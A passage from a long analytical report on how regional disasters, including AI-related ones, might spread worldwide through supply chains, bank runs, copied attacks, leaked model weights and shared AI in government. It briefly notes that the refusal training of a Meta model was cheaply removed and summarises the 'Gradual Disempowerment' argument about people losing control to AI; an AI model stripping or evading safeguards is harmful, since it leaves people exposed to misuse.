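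By November, Gulf producers were exporting about 13 million barrels of crude a day, some 80% of the pre-war level. According to Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026), about two-thirds of it leaves on tankers that cross the strait at night under American protection. The tankers travel with their locators and mobile phones switched off and transfer their cargo to other ships outside the strait. Pipelines that bypass the strait carry the rest. Iran has been attacking more of these ships, and 26 seafarers have died since the war began.

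Stockpiles can't cover a shortage forever. The Straits Times' *Oil rises for third day on report of intensified Hormuz clashes* (2026) reports that America's emergency oil reserve is at its lowest since records began in 1982. But it also reports that the International Energy Agency expects an oil surplus, so the market isn't about to run out.

Fertiliser has been harder to replace than crude oil. Before the war, almost a third of the world's trade in urea, the most widely used nitrogen fertiliser, passed through the strait, along with nearly half of the trade in sulphur, which manufacturers need for phosphate fertiliser. EnterpriseAM's *Stranded fertilizer and costly diesel could cut global harvests in 2027* (2026) reports that only eight ships carrying urea left the Gulf in September. Four of Bangladesh's five urea plants have shut since March because they ran on imported gas. The shortage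 could affect crops a season later if farmers can't get fertiliser elsewhere.

The effect on food has so far been moderate. Yeni Şafak's *Corn, soybean prices surge as Hormuz closure squeezes fertilizer supply* (2026) reports that maize prices rose 13.3% and soybean prices 22.6% over the first nine months of the year. *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026), from IFPRI, a food policy research institute in Washington, found that nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels by September but sulphur had become a major bottleneck. The International Chamber of Commerce modelled grain prices rising by as much as 81% if the disruption persisted, according to Világgazdaság's *Élelmiszerválság fenyeget* (2026). It is too early to call the food shock small, because farmers who used less fertiliser in 2026 will harvest some of those crops only in 2027,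 and forecasters expect a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that brings drought to some farming regions and floods to others.

### How export bans make a shortage worse

Russia and Ukraine together supplied more than a quarter of the world's wheat exports before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United Nations' index of food prices rose by about 13% in the following month, to its highest level since the series began in 1990. Prices had already been climbing, so the war explains only part of the peak. They fell back within about a year as farmers elsewhere planted more and ships resumed carrying grain from Ukraine.

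Governments made this shortage worse by restricting food exports. India banned most wheat exports in May 2022, and Indonesia stopped exporting palm oil for about three weeks. At their height, the restrictions covered roughly 17% of the calories traded between countries.

Suppose the world grows 1,000 million tonnes of grain. Exporting countries grow 600 and eat 500, while importing countries grow 400 and buy the remaining 100. A disaster then destroys 20 million tonnes in the exporting countries, or 2% of the world's harvest. Suppose also that the price has to rise by 5% for people to eat 1% less.

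| What exporters do | Grain they export (million tonnes) | Fall in importers' consumption | Price rise for importers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the loss evenly | 90 | 2% | 10% |
| Eat as much as before | 80 | 4% | 20% |
| Also put 20 million tonnes into storage | 60 | 8% | 40% |
| Ban all exports | 0 | 20% | 100% |

The disaster is the same size in every row. Each government that holds back grain protects its own people from a price rise but raises prices for everyone else, which gives other governments a reason to hold back theirs.

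Something like this happened with rice in 2007 and 2008. The world's rice harvest had not seriously failed, but India restricted its exports, Vietnam and others followed, and importers rushed to buy. The price roughly tripled within months. It began to fall in May 2008, when Japan signalled that it might sell some of its stockpile to the Philippines, before any of that rice had moved. Will Martin and Kym Anderson estimated in 2012 that governments' efforts to shield their own markets caused about 45% of the rise in the world rice price in that period and almost 30% of the rise in the wheat price.

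Something similar may be happening to fertiliser in 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Sulfur and Urea*, claims that Russia and China have both restricted sulphur exports during the Gulf crisis. A personal blog is weak evidence by itself, but the restrictions would help explain why sulphur has stayed scarce.

A disaster that damaged harvests in many places might leave little food to export. Florian Jehn, Łukasz Gajewski and colleagues modelled trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025). If soot from a large war between India and Pakistan dimmed the sun, most countries would lose between half and all of their imports, because the main exporters are in the regions that would cool the most. If electricity and industry failed worldwide instead, with the same total crop loss, most countries would lose up to half of their imports. The study models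 only the effect of smaller harvests, so the losses would be greater if governments also hoarded food.

### Recession for some and hunger for others

The Gulf war has harmed some countries far more than others. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports IMF forecasts that the economies of Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar will each shrink by about 16% in 2026. By comparison, the American economy shrank by about 4% in the recession of 2007–09. The IMF expects the United States to grow by 2.3% in 2026 and the euro area by 1.1%. In most rich countries, the war has meant higher prices and slower growth.

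A price rise that is a nuisance in a rich country can be dangerous in a poor one. If food prices rise by 30%, a family that spends a tenth of its income on food needs 3% more income to eat as before, and a family that spends half needs 15% more. Poor countries that import their energy also pay more for fuel, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that refined fuels cost 70% to 95% more than before the war. Their governments often have too much debt to subsidise food or fuel.

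Losses of this kind kill people. The Economist estimated that expensive energy contributed to about 68,000 deaths in Europe in the winter of 2022–23, after Russia had cut its gas deliveries. Researchers estimated 43,000 excess deaths in 2022 in Somalia, which had bought about 90% of its wheat from Russia and Ukraine. The main cause was a long drought, and costly imports made it harder to survive. ALLFED describes a similar combination in 2020, when pandemic restrictions and locust swarms together reduced food supplies far more than either might have alone.

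These figures are terrible but fall far short of a global catastrophe. The cases suggest that a broken supply chain usually causes recession abroad, and hunger where people were already close to it. A regional disaster would probably become a global catastrophe through supply chains only if it cut off exports of food, fuel or fertiliser from several large exporters at once, or if export bans spread so widely that poor importers couldn't buy these goods at all. Losing Taiwan's chips could cost rich countries far more money than either of these, but would probably kill fewer people.

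When the goods exist, a few shipments can go a long way towards relieving a shortage. A United Nations official told reporters in October that five fertiliser ships a day through the strait could supply the countries in greatest need. According to Világgazdaság, the scheme could start within ten days of an agreement between Washington and Tehran, but the talks had stalled.

### What AI-run purchasing might change

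Companies increasingly use software to forecast demand and place orders, and AI agents could take over more of this work. Their speed might help in a shortage, since an agent could check thousands of possible suppliers in an hour and redirect a shipment before the buyer's staff had read the news. AI may also help governments find weak points in supply chains before a shortage. Most firms know their own suppliers but not their suppliers' suppliers, and Fialkowski and colleagues point to recent work that uses language models to reconstruct who makes what for whom.

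Speed could also make panic buying worse. Suppose a chipmaker can fill only half of each order. A factory that needs 100 chips may order 200 to get 100, and if every customer does this, the chipmaker's orders double although nobody needs more chips. Buyers over-ordered like this during the 2021 chip shortage, and many were left with too much stock afterwards. If thousands of companies used the same AI model, their agents might all choose the same alternative supplier in the same minute and exhaust its stock. AI would help most with goods made in many places, because it can't find a substitute where none exists.

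The evidence for either effect is thin. In the beer game, a classroom exercise, players run the stages of a supply chain and usually turn a small change in demand into large swings in orders. Afshin Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues trained an AI player that kept costs lower than a standard ordering rule did when the other players behaved like typical people, but the game is simple and has only one product. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, and it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. A later version did better. Neither experiment involved a real shortage or many companies' agents competing for the same goods.

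AI could more plausibly start a supply shock than mismanage one. In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks, including at factories outside Britain. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British organisation that grades such events, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organisations. Nobody has shown that AI played a part, but such an attack needs the skills that AISI measures in its cyber ranges. An attacker who also had a country's tax records could search them for dangerous pairs of firms, as Fialkowski and colleagues did using only a few hundred thousand simulated failures.

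## Can panic and know-how spread harm that the event itself does not?

A disaster can harm people abroad even if it interrupts no supplies and nothing dangerous crosses a border, because news of it changes what people do. Depositors may empty a sound bank, criminals may copy a method that worked elsewhere, and governments may ban a technology or race to acquire it. Distance offers little protection because news reaches almost every country within minutes, but the news does harm only where people act on it.

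### How a bank run works

A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and puts most of the money into loans and bonds that pay out over years. Suppose a bank owes depositors $100 and holds $10 in cash, plus bonds that will eventually pay $95. If it keeps the bonds until they pay out, it can pay everyone. If it has to sell them today, it gets only 80 cents for each dollar they will pay.

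This bank can survive withdrawals of up to $30. It pays out its $10 in cash and sells $25 of bonds for the other $20, which leaves $70 of bonds to cover the remaining $70 of deposits. If withdrawals exceed $30, the bank has less than a dollar of assets for each dollar still on deposit. Anyone who expects more than 30% of deposits to be withdrawn is therefore better off withdrawing too, even if they think the bank would otherwise be sound.

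Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), an American bank for technology start-ups, failed in a bank run in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bank had put its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed it that morning. Deposit insurance gives customers a reason not to withdraw their money, but it covered only about 6% of SVB's deposits.

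| Bank | Year | Share of funding withdrawn | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | 1984 | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual | 2008 | 10% | 16 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 2023 | 25%, with 62% more due the next day | 1 day |
| Signature Bank | 2023 | 20%, with 9% more due the next day | 1 day |

Smartphones are probably not the main reason for the faster runs. The St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), the source of these figures, points out that large companies could already move money electronically in 1984. SVB's depositors were unusual because many shared the same investors, who reportedly advised them to withdraw, and because they talked to each other during the run. AI agents that manage companies' cash could similarly withdraw it at the same time if they ran on the same few models, even if the companies had no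 contact with each other.

### How panic reached other banks

Losses can pass directly from one lender to another. A bank with $100 of assets and $5 of its own capital fails if it has lent $6 to a bank that can't repay any of it. Losses can also pass through prices. If a failing bank sells bonds in a hurry and their price drops by 10%, another bank that holds $40 of the same bonds loses $4 of its $5 in capital. And depositors may withdraw their money from any bank that resembles the one that failed.

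Loss of confidence caused most of the damage in March 2023. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report on the 2023 banking turmoil* (2023) attributes the failure of Signature Bank in New York mainly to contagion from SVB and Silvergate, a smaller bank that had just announced its closure. Investors then lost confidence in Credit Suisse, a large Swiss bank weakened by years of scandals, although its exposure to the failed American banks was "immaterial". On 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. SVB's British subsidiary lost about 30% of its deposits in one day. It could cover the withdrawals, but it couldn't operate without its parent's technology, so the Bank of England sold it to HSBC over the weekend.

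Most of the American banks that suffered runs in March 2023 survived. *Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (2024), from the New York Fed's research blog Liberty Street Economics, used payment records to identify runs on 22 banks, only two of which failed. The runs ended within two business days. Almost all the banks borrowed to replace the lost deposits, mostly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, and three-quarters ended the week with more cash than before. They didn't have to sell assets at a loss, so they didn't spread losses by pushing down prices.

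Emergency lending is effective against panic, but it depends on working payment systems and a government that people trust. An AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down payments could both start a bank run and disable the main defence against it. Governments in poorer countries may also be unable to lend enough if their banks owe dollars.

### A model of worldwide losses

Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger (2025), in *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure*, estimated how much the world would lose if economic damage spread from country to country. Despite the title, trade rather than lending links the countries in their model. They combined IMF trade data with World Bank data on GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year. Each country's capacity is its GDP plus the size of its trade surplus or deficit. When a country loses a share ξ of its capacity,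 each trading partner loses

v × αξ / (α + 2ξ − 1)

where v is the value of the trade between them and α is a number fitted to past data. If α were 2, a country that lost 10% of its capacity would cost a partner about 17% of the value of their trade, or $5 billion if they traded $30 billion. If that partner's capacity were $500 billion, it would have lost 1%, and it would cost its own partners about 2% of their trade with it. Partners can also pass a smaller loss back to the country it came from, but only once.

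Gajewski and colleagues chose the parameter α to match countries' losses in the recession of 2007–09, starting from the American loss. The model's median predictions explained about two-thirds of the variation between countries. They then applied the model to a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that kills 57 million people and in which India loses 2.7% of its capacity and Pakistan 11.6%. Those initial losses total roughly $150 billion, and the median estimate of the worldwide loss is $812 billion, less than 1% of the world's annual output. The estimate excludes crop failures caused by soot, and a financial total reflects little of the number of deaths.

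The model can't show whether a crisis would stay regional, because it assumes that a worldwide cascade has already begun. The researchers fitted it only to countries that lost money in 2007–09, so no country in it can escape or gain. They acknowledge that it would fail for events like Russia's 2014 financial crisis, which did not spread worldwide. They also tried diverting trade from India and Pakistan to other countries, and when they diverted all of it, only India and Pakistan lost anything. But that result follows from the model's rules and is little evidence of how easily real firms could switch. The model is most useful as a rough estimate of the damage if containment fails.

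### Trading by similar machines

Regulators worry that AI could make investors behave more alike. Suppose 20 funds each hold $5 billion of the same shares. If they use different methods, some will want to buy when others sell. If they all use the same model and sell on its signal, $100 billion of shares go on sale at once, with few buyers left.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, warned in a 2026 consultation that shared models, shared data and reliance on a few providers could make firms act alike and worsen herding in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'* (2025) reports that the Bank of England gave a similar warning about correlated behaviour. The FSB has since published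 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI.

Regulators are concerned about more than herding. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August about growing leverage (investment with borrowed money) and the risks of the most advanced AI models. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) also mentions stretched share prices and weak cyber defences. These warnings are about what could happen and don't show that AI trading has caused a crisis.

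Automated trading without modern AI has caused brief crashes. On 6 May 2010, a program selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts helped push American share prices down by about 9% from the previous day's close, and prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Exchanges now pause trading after large falls, which gives people time to check whether the news justifies the price.

AI news can also move markets when trading systems are working normally. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as a leading OpenAI model on several tests. Investors feared that AI would need fewer expensive chips than they had assumed. On 27 January, the chip designer Nvidia lost 17% of its value, nearly $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. ASML, which supplies chipmaking machines, fell about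 7%. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day. They slumped again in the spring over American tariffs, but by June they were above their price before the January fall.

The fall did little damage because most shareholders could wait for prices to recover. Someone who had bought $100 of shares with $20 of their own money and $80 of borrowed money would have had $3 left after the 17% drop. Their lender would probably have demanded more cash or sold the shares, pushing prices down further. A similar fall could therefore do much more harm if investors had borrowed heavily, or if it came during a war or blackout. The Financial Stability Board (2026) reported after a June meeting that its members were particularly concerned about several shocks triggering several weaknesses at once.

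### When a method becomes public

Know-how spreads harm when people elsewhere copy an attack. In July 2016 an attacker drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Over the next 13 months, others used vehicles to kill people in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona. These attackers needed no special equipment, and they could learn the method from the news.

More difficult attacks are less likely to be copied. In 1995 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The attack was reported worldwide and the basic chemistry was already public, but no terrorist group seems to have repeated it on that scale. Even with trained chemists and its own factory, the cult produced impure sarin.

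AI could weaken this protection by supplying some of the missing skill. Suppose 1,000 people around the world want to carry out a certain attack and one in 500 has the skill, so two could try. If a public tool raised the share to one in 20, 50 could try, and they might live in dozens of countries. Each attack might harm only one city, but closing borders would not prevent the next one. Lack of materials or money and the risk of arrest would still stop many of them, so the number of attacks would probably rise by less than the number of people with the skill.

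Stolen software shows how quickly a working tool can spread. The US National Security Agency had secretly exploited a Windows flaw with a tool called EternalBlue, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Within three months, hackers linked to North Korea had used it in the WannaCry attack and the Russian military had used it in NotPetya. The agency could not take the tool back, but a patch for the flaw existed. A published method for making a pathogen would be worse, because a defence against a disease can't be downloaded like a patch.

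### Open models and leaked weights

An AI company can close the account of a customer who misuses its model, but once the weights are public, it can't monitor or switch off copies on other people's machines. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a language model, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already made copies.

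Safety training doesn't solve this, because users can undo it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues largely removed the refusals from a later Meta model for less than $200. Model weights are also more useful than a written recipe, because a user can ask the model for help when a step goes wrong.

Developers' safeguards therefore protect people mainly until an open model catches up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. The two estimates used different methods, so we can't conclude that the gap shrank by nine months. Test scores may also overstate what open models can do, since these models can do well on standard questions and worse on long, unfamiliar tasks.

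If a closed model became able to help with a new kind of attack in January and open models followed in April, governments would have three months to fix the weaknesses the attack exploits. If someone leaked the closed model's weights, governments would have no time. Hardware costs would stop most people from running a leaked copy, but probably not governments or large criminal groups.

Openness also helps defenders, as it did when Hugging Face's staff analysed the July 2026 break-in with an open-weight model. The public reports on that attack let other companies look for the same weaknesses, but attackers can read the reports too. After a regional disaster, it is probably safest to first tell the people who can fix the weakness and publish the details later. This works for software, where a few suppliers can protect many users, but less well when thousands of laboratories or city governments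 would need to know.

### Lessons from two nuclear accidents

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, and spoke only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Within five months, governments had adopted two international conventions, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others and the other covering emergency help. A broader treaty on nuclear safety followed in 1994. People outside the Soviet Union could still regard the accident as the result of a bad Soviet design, and most countries with nuclear power kept it.

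Fukushima was harder to dismiss because it happened in a rich democracy with an advanced nuclear industry. But the strongest reactions were national. Germany shut eight reactors within months and closed its last plants in 2023, while China paused approvals for new plants, then resumed them. Switzerland proposed strengthening the 1994 treaty, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration that isn't legally binding.

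Caution after a disaster can cause harm far from it. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed nuclear plants and replaced much of the lost power with coal and gas. A 2019 working paper by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. That is far more than the radiation from Fukushima is likely to have killed. An AI disaster could similarly lead governments abroad to ban useful medical or safety systems that had little to do with it.

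### Cooperation or blame

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that an AI crisis could make international cooperation possible by briefly making the consequences of inaction too serious to ignore. Their paper, from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, attributes the present deadlock largely to competition between the United States and China, weak international institutions and private companies' control over the technology.

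The paper compares three crises. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter rules for banks. WannaCry led to better national cyber defences but little international regulation. COVID-19 produced blame and competition for vaccines, although every country had an interest in controlling the virus. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting cooperation if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers equally, experts are trusted, and institutions to coordinate the response already exist.

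A regional disaster would usually not meet the second condition. If an AI-enabled outbreak killed people only in South America, the United States and China could treat it as someone else's problem or blame each other's companies. Countries can still reach agreements without suffering equal harm, as they did after Chernobyl. Wilkinson and colleagues credit those agreements partly to a threat to life that crossed borders and partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which gave governments a place to negotiate, but no comparable agency inspects AI.

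The history of nuclear weapons also supports the pessimistic view. The atomic bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed every government that such weapons worked. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy the following year, but the talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI-enabled attack that succeeded in one region could likewise show governments seeking the capability that it works.

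Secrecy can prevent anyone from learning from a disaster. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. A company or government that caused a contained AI disaster would have similar reasons to hide it, and neighbouring countries would have no radioactive cloud to detect.

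Three crises and a few older cases are too few to predict how governments would respond, and Wilkinson and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different responses rather than to measure how often crises lead to reform. Their advice does not depend on the prediction, though. They recommend that governments draft agreements in advance, give AI safety institutes formal roles in emergencies and set up private channels between rivals. They cite an amendment phasing down greenhouse gases called HFCs. The United States had drafted it years before governments agreed to it in 2016. A draft like that would take little work to prepare, and governments could sign it after a regional AI disaster before their attention moved on.

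## Would the failure of AI-run government stay in one country?

In an AI-run government, software rather than officials would decide, for example, who receives a pension or which company builds a road. As of late 2026, no country is known to have gone that far. But governments have automated smaller decisions for years, and some of those systems failed badly. The harm stayed inside one country each time, but it might spread if many governments relied on the same AI, if a state collapsed, or if whoever controlled a state's AI turned it against other countries.

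### How far governments have gone

Albania has the most famous example of AI in government. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella and put it in charge of public procurement, the state's purchases of goods and services. Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on a government website. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that, a year after the appointment, the head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. bne IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* also describes evaluating tenders as a future role for Diella. Prosecutors have charged senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, with rigging tenders, but there is no sign that anyone used Diella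 to do it.

It is unclear who would answer for a bad decision. Tirana Times (2025) reports that a presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella, but the opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who is liable for its decisions. In November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for some types of procurement. He said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. For now the plan is for AI to analyse risks and prepare documents (Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*).

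Other governments use AI mainly for advice. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help draft and amend laws. A few months later Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Official plans probably understate how much governments rely on AI, because staff also use unapproved tools. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) warns that this sends sensitive information to platforms hosted abroad.

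### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had received too much welfare. It compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the figures seemed to disagree, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains.

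The system's error was to spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, the system calculated that they had earned $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, so they seemed to owe money back.

Australia's Robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent, although the government has put the number of victims at more than 500,000. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* says the government wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, found that the scheme had caused suicides. Reuters' *Australia agrees to record 309m payout* (2025) puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, including a further A$475 million that the Federal Court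 approved in June 2026 (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*).

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. Officials often demanded back everything a family had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 the authority also used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk. According to Statistics Netherlands, the authorities placed 1,675 children from affected families in care between 2015 and 2021, though some of those families may have had other problems too. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

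### Why the harm stopped at the border

Both systems applied one country's law to one country's records. Australia's tax data could not produce a debt notice in Germany, and no other government depended on the Dutch fraud model. Both countries also had courts and parliaments that could make officials stop. The Australian government abandoned its method only around the time the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, three years after heavy public criticism began.

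Courts were slow to intervene. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the policy of full repayment for years and changed its position only in October 2019. Still, people could take a government to court because an official body had made each decision under a published law. A decision would be harder to challenge if nobody could say who had made it, which is the question now before Albania's Constitutional Court.

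Similar failures have happened separately elsewhere. From 2013 to 2015, a computer system in the US state of Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Officials reviewed about 22,000 of those cases and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Australia launched Robodebt, its automated system for recovering welfare debts, just as Michigan was withdrawing its own system from unsupervised use. Neither failure caused the other, but Australia didn't benefit from Michigan's experience either.

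The Australian and Dutch systems were much simpler than today's AI. A person could show that Robodebt was wrong with a payslip and a calculator, whereas the reasons for a language model's decision can be hard to trace. Language models are also general, so one company can sell the same model to the Australian welfare agency and the Dutch tax authority, and a defect in it could affect both.

### Many governments, one model

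In an "algorithmic monoculture," many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, so they share any defect in it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can ask its own manager to rank them or buy a ranking from an algorithm, which gives every buyer the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm takes the next name on a list whose errors have already affected the first, whereas its own manager would have ranked the candidates independently.

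For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 points to either firm. A manager ranks the best one first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With a standard formula for how rankings go wrong, called the Mallows model, the average results are:

| Choices | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use managers | 6.21 | 6.21 |
| Only firm 1 uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.14 |
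| Both use the algorithm | 6.18 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm chooses. But when both choose it, both end up slightly worse off than if they had kept their managers.

The loss in this example is only about half a percent. For a more general model with any number of firms and sources of advice, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that letting firms choose their advice freely always yields at least half the value of the best possible arrangement, which they call "rather reassuring". But the guarantee requires each source of advice to be more likely right than wrong about which of two candidates is better, and it weakens when the advice is systematically biased. It also concerns the total value of decisions, whereas the spread of a disaster depends more on whether bad decisions happen everywhere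 at the same time.

Using models from different companies may not do much to keep governments from making the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

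Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. When the correlation between every pair of *n* forecasters is ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of

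n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters of the same quality. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters, but three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth only 1.2. Ten copies of one model do little better, at about 1.4 in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026). A government that asked three companies' models whether to evacuate a city would be getting little more than one opinion.

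These measurements have limits. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models and on which questions we ask. If a question is misleading, sensible people will make the same mistake too. The models in Spiro's study are now old. Shared errors do harm only if people act on them, and Spiro found no sign that human forecasters had begun to copy the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. But the study was too small to detect a modest effect, and its forecasters were unusually skilled. An overworked benefits officer might defer to a model more readily.

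Robodebt affected nearly 2% of Australians. If a shared model made a mistake on that scale in every country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with about 1.4 billion people, about 25 million people would receive false debts. That would be a terrible failure, but the main harm would be financial. A shared fault would be more likely to kill many people if it affected food aid, medicine rationing or disaster warnings and officials failed to notice for weeks.

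Governments that share a model apply it to different laws and records, so a defect in it would probably not show up everywhere at once. Countries warned by a failure elsewhere could switch the model off if they still had staff who could do the work. A government can also run its own model, and the experiments in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) suggest that this is possible on local computers at modest cost. But many governments would probably adapt an American or Chinese open model and inherit its defects.

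### What a failed state costs its neighbours

AI could contribute to the collapse of a state even if other countries' systems worked properly. If a government replaced the officials who pay soldiers and pensioners with AI, and the software then failed for months, the government might lose control of the army and the confidence of the public. No state has collapsed this way, but many have failed for other reasons.

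In a 2007 paper, Lisa Chauvet, Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler estimated that failing states cost the world about $276 billion a year in lost growth, roughly half a percent of world output at the time. Neighbouring countries bore much of that cost. Earlier work by Collier and Hoeffler on civil wars helps explain why. They estimated that a civil war lowers a country's own growth by about 2.2 percentage points a year and each neighbour's by about 0.9. If a country with a $20 billion economy has three neighbours with $50 billion each, it loses $440 million in a year of war and they lose about $1.35 billion together. These figures are rough because the effect of a war on its neighbours is hard to separate from droughts or falling export prices that hurt the whole region.

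People who flee a failing state mostly stay nearby. Nearly eight million people have left Venezuela since its economy collapsed in the 2010s, and more than four-fifths of them live elsewhere in Latin America and the Caribbean. A large influx can strain schools, hospitals and housing, and may also spread conflict. Idean Salehyan and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found in 2006 that countries that took in refugees from their neighbours had a higher risk of civil war, although very few refugees take up arms. Some of these effects reach further. More than a million people crossed the Mediterranean to Europe in 2015, many of them from Syria, and the arrivals changed politics across the continent.

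The largest modern state to break up was the Soviet Union, in 1991. Researchers estimated that 2.5 to 3 million more Russian adults died in middle age over the following decade than expected from earlier death rates. Cuba, which had relied on Soviet trade, lost about a third of its output. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were left with nuclear weapons, which they gave up by 1996 after negotiating with Russia and the United States. Even the collapse of a superpower was therefore a regional catastrophe, but it could have become something worse if those governments had refused to negotiate or if someone had stolen a warhead.

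### Would rivals have to copy?

Governments might adopt a harmful system because their competitors have. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies in this way without a sudden AI takeover. Institutions serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. States need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff offices, and even a dictator needs police officers who are willing to obey.

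If AI did that work, a government would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which can ignore their citizens because they live on oil or other income that doesn't depend on those citizens' work. The problem would then spread between institutions. Companies could use profits from AI to influence laws. If the state tried to help by taxing those companies and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state more than it depended on them. In a milder outcome, people would remain comfortable but have little influence. In the worst case, they would be unable to get land, energy or food.

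Kulveit and colleagues say that this loss of control would be "global and permanent". Competition between countries would spread it. Suppose a country that delegated widely to AI grew by 5% a year while one that held back grew by 2%. The first country's economy would double in size relative to the second's in about 24 years. If the first country grew by 10%, this would take about nine years. The cautious country might then be too weak to defend itself or to influence the rules of trade. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least control.

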